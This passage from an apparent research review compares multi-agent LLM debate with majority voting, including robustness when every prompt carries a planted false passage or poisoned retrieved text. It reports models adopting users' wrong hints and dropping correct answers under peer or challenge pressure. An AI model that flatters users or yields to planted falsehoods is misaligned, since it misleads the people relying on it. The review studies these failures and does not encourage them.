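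If the agents continue their discussion until all three hold the average belief, and then vote independently, the majority is right with probability $3(0.6)^2 - 2(0.6)^3 = 0.648$. If the discussion instead ends in full agreement, with each agent's opening answer equally likely to prevail, the group is right exactly as often as its average member was at the start. The table's numbers are hypothetical.

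| Exposed agents | Vote without discussion | Beliefs averaged, then an independent vote | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.8 |
| One | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.6 |
| Two | 0.296 | 0.352 | 0.4 |
| Three | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.2 |

Discussion lowers accuracy when one agent has been exposed to the false passage and raises it when two have, although the agents follow the same rule in both cases and never examine the passage. A vote amplifies whichever answer is more likely. Averaging weakens this amplification when the agents begin with different beliefs, and full agreement removes it. Reducing the amplification improves accuracy only when the more likely answer is wrong.

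The case with one exposed agent shows how averaging makes a correct majority less likely. The expected number of right answers is 1.8 out of three with or without averaging. Without averaging, exactly two agents are right 57.6% of the time and all three are right 12.8% of the time. With averaging, the figures are 43.2% and 21.6%. A majority needs only two right answers, so a third is surplus, and averaging produces that surplus more often.

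A positive interaction effect in a mostly exposed group is therefore not enough to show that the agents recognised false information. A smaller loss from the clean score is not enough either. When all three agents are exposed, the vote loses 79.2 points and the group that always agrees loses 60. The second group loses less because it began with a lower score and stopped amplifying the error, even though it filtered out no false information.

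#### How close are real groups to full agreement?

Long debates come close. Batra and colleagues ran three agents for twelve rounds and found that 94 to 99% of initially divided groups became unanimous. They also estimated how many independent voters the group was worth. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents in whether they are right, three agents count as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

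independent ones. On questions that had divided the group, this number fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. Agents that had spent the same number of rounds rereading only their own work were still worth 1.70 to 2.10.

The assumption that each opening answer is equally likely to prevail is less accurate. It implies that a group split two to one would settle on the majority's answer 67% of the time. Among groups in Batra and colleagues' three-round debates that began with such a split and ended unanimous, 73 to 83% settled on the majority's answer, depending on the model. Using those rates in the illustration gives an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.65 with one exposed agent and 0.35 to 0.38 with two. Real agreement would then fall between the last column of the table and a plain vote, still doing worse than the vote with one exposed agent and better with two. The debates contained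 no planted passages, so the rates under misinformation may differ.

Agents also often agree on wrong answers. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which the agents had disagreed at first. By the third round, they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%).

### Does passing messages lose information?

Tran and Kiela reach a similar doubt about groups by a different route, through information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything available to a single agent, and $M$ the messages that a group produces from $C$. Since the messages depend on $Y$ only through $C$, a result called the data processing inequality applies:

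$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising or discussing a text can't add information about the answer that the text didn't contain.

They turn this into a statement about errors. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve by looking only at $X$. Take the best method for answering from the messages. Someone who has the full context can generate the same messages from it and then apply that method, so the full context allows an error rate at least as low:

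$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$$

The proof is sound, but it compares readers that make the best possible use of what they are given. A real model can fail to connect the necessary facts even when they are all in its prompt, and it may do better with a short list of the relevant ones, although the list adds no information. Voting adds no information about the question either. It helps because a single sample does not reliably show what the model can already work out.

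The inequality is also a weaker argument against debate than against a chain of agents that pass on summaries. Debaters normally keep the original question in their prompts, so reading messages doesn't take information away from them. If agents search separately and find different pages, the group has more information than any one member. The inequality then favours a single agent only if that agent receives all the pages.

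### When the reasoning is damaged

Tran and Kiela recognise the gap between ideal and real readers, and predict that groups will catch up when a single agent uses its context poorly. They tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts, at a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. The group was a pipeline in which a planner split the question into steps, one agent handled each step in turn, and a final agent assembled the answer.

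The researchers damaged the text of the model's thinking, then had the model answer from the damaged version. They deleted words, replaced words with a mask symbol, substituted random tokens, or inserted irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the pipeline scored 22.9%.

| Damage to the thinking text | Single agent | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 30% deleted | 24.5% | 22.1% |
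| 50% deleted | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30% masked | 23.4% | 22.1% |
| 50% masked | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 30% replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced at random | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 irrelevant sentences | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| 20 irrelevant sentences | 25.4% | 23.2% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences | 25.6% | 23.3% |

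The clearest reversal came when random tokens replaced 70% of the thinking. The single agent lost 6 points and the pipeline lost 0.4, which left the pipeline 2.5 points ahead. The 95% intervals don't overlap (18.5 to 21.1% for the single agent and 22.0 to 24.0% for the pipeline). Heavy masking produced a smaller reversal, and heavy deletion didn't produce one.

The pipeline may have resisted the damage because its agents could still read undamaged text. As Tran and Kiela describe it, the damage affected only the thinking, and each step also wrote a short output for the next agent to read. A single agent that wrote down intermediate results between periods of thinking might have been protected in the same way, but Tran and Kiela didn't test one.

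The experiment supports their prediction that a single agent's advantage depends on how well it uses its context, but it doesn't test resistance to misinformation. Random tokens are obvious nonsense, whereas a false passage reads like any other text and supports a particular wrong answer. The irrelevant sentences were the most natural-looking form of damage, and the single agent stayed 2 to 3 points ahead when they were added. The group was also a pipeline rather than a debate, and the comparison included no vote.

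## When does the voting baseline itself fail?

Voting removes errors that differ from sample to sample but keeps errors that most samples share. When samples share their errors, a debating group can beat the vote even if it is bad at catching false information. Beating the vote is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the vote was a reasonably strong baseline.

The voting theorem described earlier requires the right answer to be the most probable one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right answer approaches zero as the number of samples grows. This illustrative table shows both cases for a question with two options.

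| Chance that one sample is right | Vote of 9 | Vote of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

### Errors that repeat every time

A *self-consistent error* is a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly to the same question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took one greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 for each question, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

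They did this for nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models get larger, voting therefore cannot correct a growing share of their remaining mistakes. In Pinhanez and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B kept repeating wrong answers on 18% of questions, and these come close to the definition of self-consistent errors.

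Recent frontier models repeat their mistakes too. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) cites a test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The two models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

Repeated errors are also hard to detect. A common method, semantic entropy, groups a model's samples by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. With Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied. When the errors were repeated, it did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This drop is almost inevitable, because repeated errors have no spread to measure. But the score of a detector that uses the probabilities of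 the answer's tokens instead of spread also fell, from 82% to 63%.

A different model may help, because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B.

### When 64 samples do worse than one

An error defeats a vote if it is the most common answer, even if it doesn't appear in every sample. Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, drawing 64 samples per question from each of two small models that don't reason at length. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of the full vote with that of one sample.

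| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which the vote does worse | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| The same, on 151 held-out questions | 60.3% | 65.6% |

The last row reports a confirmation test. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and predicted, before analysing the other 151, that the vote would do worse on at least a third of them. The lower ends of the 95% intervals are 53% and 58%, both well above a third.

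Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, if its gains on the other questions outweigh the losses. Suppose a single sample has a 10% chance of being right on each of six questions and a 60% chance on each of four others. Its average accuracy is 30%. A vote over very many samples is almost always wrong on the six and almost always right on the four, so its average is about 40%.

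Many of the losses may have been lucky guesses that voting removed. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and Llama-3-8B barely beats that. The 56.6% and 65.7% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of questions that voting turns from right to wrong. But on the worst question for each model, voting lowered the chance of a right answer by 46 or 47 percentage points.

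A vote can also lower the average score. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a single call. The runs shared some misreadings of the video, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots. The gap of about a point could be chance, but the vote did not remove these shared errors.

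#### Can the samples warn of a bad vote?

The problem would matter less if a few samples could show which questions to vote on. Someone with the answer key could gain 14 to 17 points over a single sample by picking the best number of samples for each question. Bahuguna estimates a realistic gain of 10 to 14 points after correcting for using the same samples to choose that number and to score it. Three warning signals that don't need the answer key captured almost none of this gain or showed little promise of capturing it.

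The simplest signal is agreement among samples. Bahuguna's rule drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, 0.1 points below always voting over 64, while using about a third fewer samples. High agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When at least 75% of all samples agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

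A second rule used the model's average uncertainty over all the tokens it wrote, and did no better. In a later run with Qwen, only one token of an average 602-token response was the answer, so the average uncertainty mostly reflected how predictable the wording was.

The third signal was the probability of the answer token. Even in samples that differed from the most common answer, the odds in favour of the sample's own answer were typically hundreds of millions to one. Among samples for the same question, right answer tokens had no higher probability than wrong ones. Bahuguna didn't build a voting rule from this signal, so a cleverer use of it might still work.

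### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that models make less varied mistakes when they reason at length, although one might expect more variety because each sample can follow a different path. The study used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning from the same parameters, so differences in training don't confound the comparison. Including four other models, it covers 74,944 samples, eight per question for each model and mode.

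Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If four of six wrong samples give one answer and two give another, $C = (12 + 2)/30 = 0.47$. The table gives averages for the two Qwen3 models.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
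|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. This may be because a reasoning model gets fewer questions wrong, and those left over may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. Wrong answers still coincided more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions to include. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is mainly that they all point in the same direction, and the ten comparisons involve only two models.

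Voting still helps reasoning models. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, whether or not the models reasoned. When fewer than half the samples were right, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

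Weighting the votes by signs of confidence didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods across eight model settings and five tests, for a total of 280 combinations. None significantly beat the plain vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result on 98.5% of questions, which left little room for improvement. Leaving out these weights therefore doesn't make the plain vote a weaker baseline.

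Althoubi also suggests that agreement failed as a warning signal in Bahuguna's experiment because errors were concentrated. That can't be the whole reason, since neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

### A popular wrong answer, or samples that depend on each other?

Researchers often describe repeated mistakes as correlation between samples. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, applies the formula given earlier for three debating agents to any number of samples. $N$ samples count as $N/(1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6. That makes the problem sound like a shortage of votes, but a vote can fail in a way that has nothing to do with its size. *Odds Law* (2026) lets $p(S)$ be the chance that a voter is right given everything the voters share, $S$, which for a language model includes the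 question and the prompt. As the number of voters grows,

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a model's chance of answering correctly is 0.6 on some questions and 0.9 on others, its samples' errors are correlated across the test, but a vote over enough samples still gets nearly every question right. If the chance is 0.4 on a fifth of the questions, a vote over many samples gets nearly all of that fifth wrong.

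Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement among wrong samples comes from lopsided answer probabilities alone. In their data, a model had answered each question in several separate runs of many samples. They analyzed each run whose most common answer was wrong.

1. Use the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one.
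2. Simulate new runs by drawing independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the simulated runs that also end in a wrong vote.
3. Divide the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average agreement in the real ones.

A ratio near 1 means that independent samples, with one wrong answer more likely than the others, would agree about as much as the real samples did. For models in the GPT-4.1 family, the ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, a mathematics test without answer options. For five open-weight models, it was about 1 on both tests.

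The leftover agreement in the GPT-4.1 data may come from differences between runs rather than dependence between samples within a run. The data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so the most common wrong answer may have changed from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues let the probabilities vary between simulated runs, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real data showed. The open-weight runs all used the same procedure, so the GPT-4.1 and open-weight results may differ because of the prompts rather than the models.

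Samples drawn separately from one prompt can't influence each other, but they share the same answer probabilities, and drawing more samples doesn't change those. Changing the prompt might, but *Model Capability Dominates* found that giving each voter a different problem-solving strategy didn't improve the vote. Prompt changes moved the score by about 2 points at most, while switching from a 20-billion-parameter model to a 120-billion-parameter one moved it by 8.

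### The same false text in every prompt

A false passage that appears in every prompt shifts the answer probabilities for all the samples. Whether voting then protects the system depends on the size of the shift. In the illustration at the start of this section, a passage that lowers each sample's chance of being right from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the accuracy of a single sample by 20 percentage points, but that of a 65-sample majority vote by only 5. If the passage lowers the chance to 0.4, a single sample loses 40 points and the vote loses 95. A real test will usually contain questions of both kinds, so its average loss covers some questions where voting reduces the loss and others where voting increases it.

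False hints pull samples towards the same wrong answer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models multiple-choice science questions, along with a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen wrong option. Depending on the model, 35 to 89% of wrong answers repeated the suggestion. If errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 33% would have matched it, so one model barely followed the hint and others followed it closely.

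They also drew 50 samples for each of 50 questions and measured the spread of answers, on a scale from 0 (always the same option) to 2 (all four equally often). The hint reduced the spread for six of the seven models. For Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 0.64 to 0.03, so the samples almost always agreed and voting could change little. Accuracy on a question without a false hint only weakly predicted accuracy with one, so a model that answers reliably without a hint may still be easy to mislead. But Nam and colleagues report the accuracy of individual samples, not of a vote, so their results don't show how much accuracy a vote would have lost.

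Irrelevant text can cause shared errors even when it isn't false. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (2024) tested self-consistency on prompts with many documents. When the useful document came early in a set of 30, samples from Qwen-2.5-7B kept drawing on later, irrelevant ones, and voting amplified the mistake.

Using different models doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same false evidence. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two models' self-consistent errors, but *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that when all the retrieved text was poisoned, three models from three companies agreed at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. Giving the voters different evidence is more promising. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022), a majority vote based on the original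 poisoned articles changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.0 points, while methods that retrieved new articles did better. The models in that study are much older than today's chatbots.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has the closest direct measurement of self-consistency when every sample sees the same distraction. Eight models answered 200 radiology questions, each with a doctor's explanation supporting the right answer and one sentence that distracted from it or partly conflicted with it. A single greedy answer was right 94.5% of the time, and a vote, usually over 20 samples, was right 94.6% of the time.

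This is weak evidence about persuasive false passages, because the correct explanation was still in the prompt. Across all 34 models in the study, the added sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, so there was almost no loss for a vote to reverse or increase. Wind and colleagues also didn't run self-consistency on the explanation without the distracting sentence, so the sentence's effect on the vote's accuracy is unknown.

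When Wang and colleagues put corrupted worked examples in every prompt, the vote's accuracy fell by more points than the single answer's. But the corruption consisted of random numbers, which don't support a particular wrong answer as a false passage does. Becker and colleagues used persuasive passages, but their votes had only three samples. No published study appears to have measured how a vote's accuracy changes as the number of samples grows from one to dozens when every prompt contains the same persuasive falsehood.

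### Which baselines should a robustness claim report?

The matched vote can be a weak baseline, so evidence that a group is robust should include other single-model results. Suppose every prompt contains a passage that leaves each sample with a 0.2 chance of being right. A nine-sample vote would then score 0.02. A debating group that scores 0.15 beats the vote but does worse than one sample. Reporting only the vote would make the group appear to have resisted the passage.

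The first addition should therefore be the average accuracy of the individual samples drawn for the vote. This requires no extra computation and varies less than the accuracy of a single run. Picking the best run after seeing the scores would make the baseline too strong.

Researchers should also report the vote's accuracy at several sample counts, for example 3, 9 and the number that matches the debate's compute. They can estimate the smaller votes by repeatedly drawing subsets from the largest pool, as Bahuguna did, keeping the exposed share the same in each subset. If accuracy under the passage falls as the vote grows, the vote is amplifying the error. Researchers should report the share of questions on which the larger vote does worse too, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on most questions.

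The third baseline is one long reasoning run that uses about as many tokens as the debate. Debating agents get several chances to reconsider an answer, and a single model may be able to do the same in a long run without peers. Althoubi's results suggest that such a run would be a stronger baseline on ordinary questions, but this may not hold when the prompt is misleading. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning often made models worse at resisting a user's mistaken suggestions, with drops of up to 6.4%. The run therefore needs testing both with and without the misleading text.

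The model should be free to stop reasoning when it is done, even if it has tokens left. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point lowered accuracy. If the model uses fewer tokens than the debate, researchers should report both totals.

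## When does discussion repair errors that a vote keeps, and when does it lose right answers?

A debate and a vote can score about the same on a test while getting different questions right. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 300 questions from MuSiQue, the test that requires several linked facts. A vote over three samples got 40.3% right, and a debate between two agents got 43.7%. The debate was right on 47 questions that the vote got wrong, and wrong on 37 that the vote got right.

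Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, define an *override* as replacing the vote's answer with a different one. An override is a *rescue* if the vote was wrong and the new answer is right, and a *regression* if the vote was right and the new answer is wrong. The numbers of rescues and regressions are the two counts in the paired formula given earlier.

For Llama, the debate's lead calculated with the formula is 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +9, so it could easily be due to chance. The debate also used more compute, even though both systems had the same limit of 960 tokens per question. It made seven calls and typically wrote 518 tokens, while the vote made three calls and typically wrote 26.

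Whether rescues outnumber regressions depends heavily on how often the vote is right to begin with. If the vote has accuracy $a$, and discussion repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and loses a share $l$ of its right ones, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,l.$$

Llama's debates repaired 26% of the wrong votes and lost 31% of the right ones. They improved accuracy overall only because the vote was wrong more often than right. On GSM8K, the same model's vote was right on 125 of 150 problems and the debate on 91, so the debate lost at least 34 right answers. Debaters could write at most 192 tokens per turn, compared with 320 for each vote sample, so unfinished arithmetic may explain some of this loss. If a vote is right 80% of the time and discussion repairs a quarter of its errors, losing just over 6% of its right answers cancels the gain. A group whose members are mostly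 misled can lose a much larger share and still improve, because it has few right answers to lose.

Some rescues occur by chance, because two runs of the same procedure give different answers to some questions. If a system has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, half of all pairs of runs will contain one right and one wrong answer. Hu and colleagues' debaters were subject to this variation because they wrote new opening answers instead of revising the three samples used in the vote. Researchers can measure the variation by running the vote twice and counting the rescues and regressions between the two runs. Only changes beyond that level need discussion to explain them.

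### What can overturn a wrong vote?

Ma and Zhang gave 150 competition-mathematics questions to three open-weight reasoning models and took a vote over 16 responses from each. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When a vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases (95% interval, 32 to 56%). In the other 57%, picking a different answer from the same responses could not have corrected the error. Agents that merely adopt one another's answers face the same limit, so discussion can correct these errors only if an agent produces an answer that none has given yet.

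The researchers then collected eight further responses per question and overrode the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. These responses came from the same model reasoning again, from programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, or from a second "helper" model. Nobody read anybody else's work, so this wasn't a debate, but it shows which kinds of second opinion can correct a vote. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. (The helper rows average the results for three pairs of models each.)

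| Source of the further responses | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model reasoning again | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs that a computer ran | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model changed very little. In 31% of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses repeated the wrong answer. In another 60%, no answer appeared in five or more responses.

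Programs did better, producing 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 questions when five of eight had to agree. Requiring six to agree removed the regressions and kept 2.59 of the rescues. The net gains at the two settings are close, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the stricter rule removed the regressions. Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict the same programs' output overturned no votes. However, the overrides in that test came from only five questions.

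The more accurate helpers produced the most rescues, but one could simply use those helpers alone. Adding Qwen3-30B's responses raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 14.0 points, yet the combination scored 0.4 points below a vote over Qwen's eight responses alone. Likewise, if a debate between unequal models improves on the weaker one, that is little evidence for debate unless the result also beats the stronger model working alone.

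### Why can agents improve without the group improving?

In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of agent-problem pairs and from right to wrong in 4.0%. The debates still only tied with votes over nine samples.

Discussion can make individual agents more accurate without improving their majority vote. Suppose three agents discuss 100 questions, and discussion corrects 23 of their 300 answers and spoils 12, which is close to the measured rates. Suppose also that 15 of the corrections come from an agent whose two peers were already right, and the other 8 turn a wrong majority into a right one. Of the spoiled answers, 4 leave a right majority in place and 8 destroy one. The average agent is now right more often, but the vote gains 8 right answers and loses 8, so its accuracy doesn't change.

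Real groups show a related effect. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten identical agents. Each agent answered once and revised twice, and the group returned its most common final answer. In one condition, the agents read their nine peers' work before revising, and in another, each agent saw only its own previous answer. These are the results for two of the models on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers.

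| Model and condition | Average agent | Vote of ten | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, debating | 56.1% | 58.8% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, revising alone | 54.0% | 61.0% | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, debating | 36.9% | 39.3% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, revising alone | 32.2% | 41.0% | 8.8 |

The debating agents were individually better than agents that revised alone, by 2 points for Qwen and nearly 5 for Llama, but their groups were no better and probably slightly worse, though Llama's 1.7-point deficit could be chance. Debate made the agents agree more, so voting improved less on their individual answers. Average agreement among the Qwen agents was 83.5% after debate and 73.0% after revising alone. This loss of variety is a simpler explanation than Bertalanič and Fortuna's, which is that the vote discarded what the agents had learned.

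In Ferreira and colleagues' study, discussion overturned 42.9% of wrong opening majorities in groups of identical models and 63.7% in mixed teams. Mixed teams may have recovered more often simply because the dissenter was a stronger model that didn't share the others' mistake, rather than because they argued better.

Taking more samples from the same mixed teams repaired at least as many errors as debate did. On knowledge questions, the nine-sample vote beat the team's best member by at least 10 points in 22 cases where debate didn't, and the reverse happened in 4.

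### Does disagreement show where debate is needed?

Debate would be more useful if a signal that takes little compute could identify the questions on which debate will correct a wrong vote. An obvious candidate is disagreement among the samples, with debate used only when the vote is split.

Hu and colleagues found that debating only the questions on which samples disagree misses many of the rescues. Of the 47 questions that debate rescued for Llama, all three samples had agreed on the same wrong answer on 17, two of three had agreed on 14, and all three had differed on 16. The paper's abstract describes 66% of the rescued questions (31 of 47) as unanimous, but that includes the two-to-one votes. The unanimous share is 36%, which is still large, given that none of these questions would be debated under a disagreement rule.

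The table shows how often debate repaired a wrong vote and lost a right one at each level of agreement. It includes the second model in the study, Ministral 3 8B, for which debate scored 2 points below the vote. (The numbers of right and wrong votes follow from the percentages in the paper.)

| Three samples | Llama: wrong votes repaired | Llama: right votes lost | Ministral: wrong votes repaired | Ministral: right votes lost |
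|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Two agree | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| All differ | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

Debate corrected roughly a quarter of Llama's wrong votes and a fifth of Ministral's, and the rate was about the same whether or not the samples agreed. The amount of disagreement among samples therefore barely helps predict whether debate can fix a wrong vote.

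When Llama's three samples all differed, debate turned a right answer wrong on only 2 of 74 questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe, but the vote was right on only 12 of those questions, so debate had few right answers to lose. When Ministral's samples all differed, debate lost half of the few answers the vote had right. Debate helps on such questions mainly because the vote does so poorly on them. Three different answers give no majority, and a few more samples might have worked as well as a debate.

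A rule that started a debate only when all three samples differed beat the better of the two fixed procedures by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both intervals include zero. Always choosing correctly between the vote and the debate would have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points, though some of that gain comes from luck, since there are two attempts at each question. Classifiers that also used the length of the question and its context did no better than the rule.

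Hu and colleagues also challenged Llama on the 127 questions where its samples were unanimous. They asked it for one reason its answer might be wrong, then asked whether to change or keep the answer. It chose to change all 127, including the 66 it had got right. Llama may change its answer whenever it is challenged, or the wording may have pushed it towards changing. The researchers didn't run the obvious check of asking for a reason the answer might be right. Either way, because Llama chose to change every answer, its choices can't show which questions need a debate.

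### How do agents lose right answers?

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents answered, then revised twice after reading one another's work. Each result averages five runs of 100 questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a majority vote on the agents' opening answers to the group's majority answer after debate.

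| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
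| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

After discussion, all ten groups got worse on CommonsenseQA and seven got worse on MMLU, but six improved on GSM8K. Many of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs, so the consistent decline on CommonsenseQA is more informative than any single figure. A group of three Mistral agents fell to 24.4% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give with four options, so it is worth checking whether unreadable answers caused the low score.

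The debate in this comparison used nine responses and the vote used three, so the gains from debate may come from the extra responses. The losses are evidence against discussion because they occurred even with those extra responses.

Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues attributed this to social pressure and tried to counter it by telling the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. The agents still gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

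Some of these losses are the price of a sensible policy. Suppose that on a two-option question each agent is independently right 80% of the time, and one agent finds that both peers disagree with it. The chance that the lone agent is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2^2}{0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2} = 0.2.$$

An agent that is alone against a majority should switch to the majority's answer, even though it will give up a right answer one time in five. The group loses nothing in those cases, because a vote would have discarded the lone answer anyway. Discussion does harm when it breaks up a correct majority, so researchers should count those cases separately from the number of agents that change their answers.

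Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often agents dropped a right answer or fixed a wrong one from one round to the next. Their second test, MMLU-Hard, has questions from five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

| Model and test | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed | Debate | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
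| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

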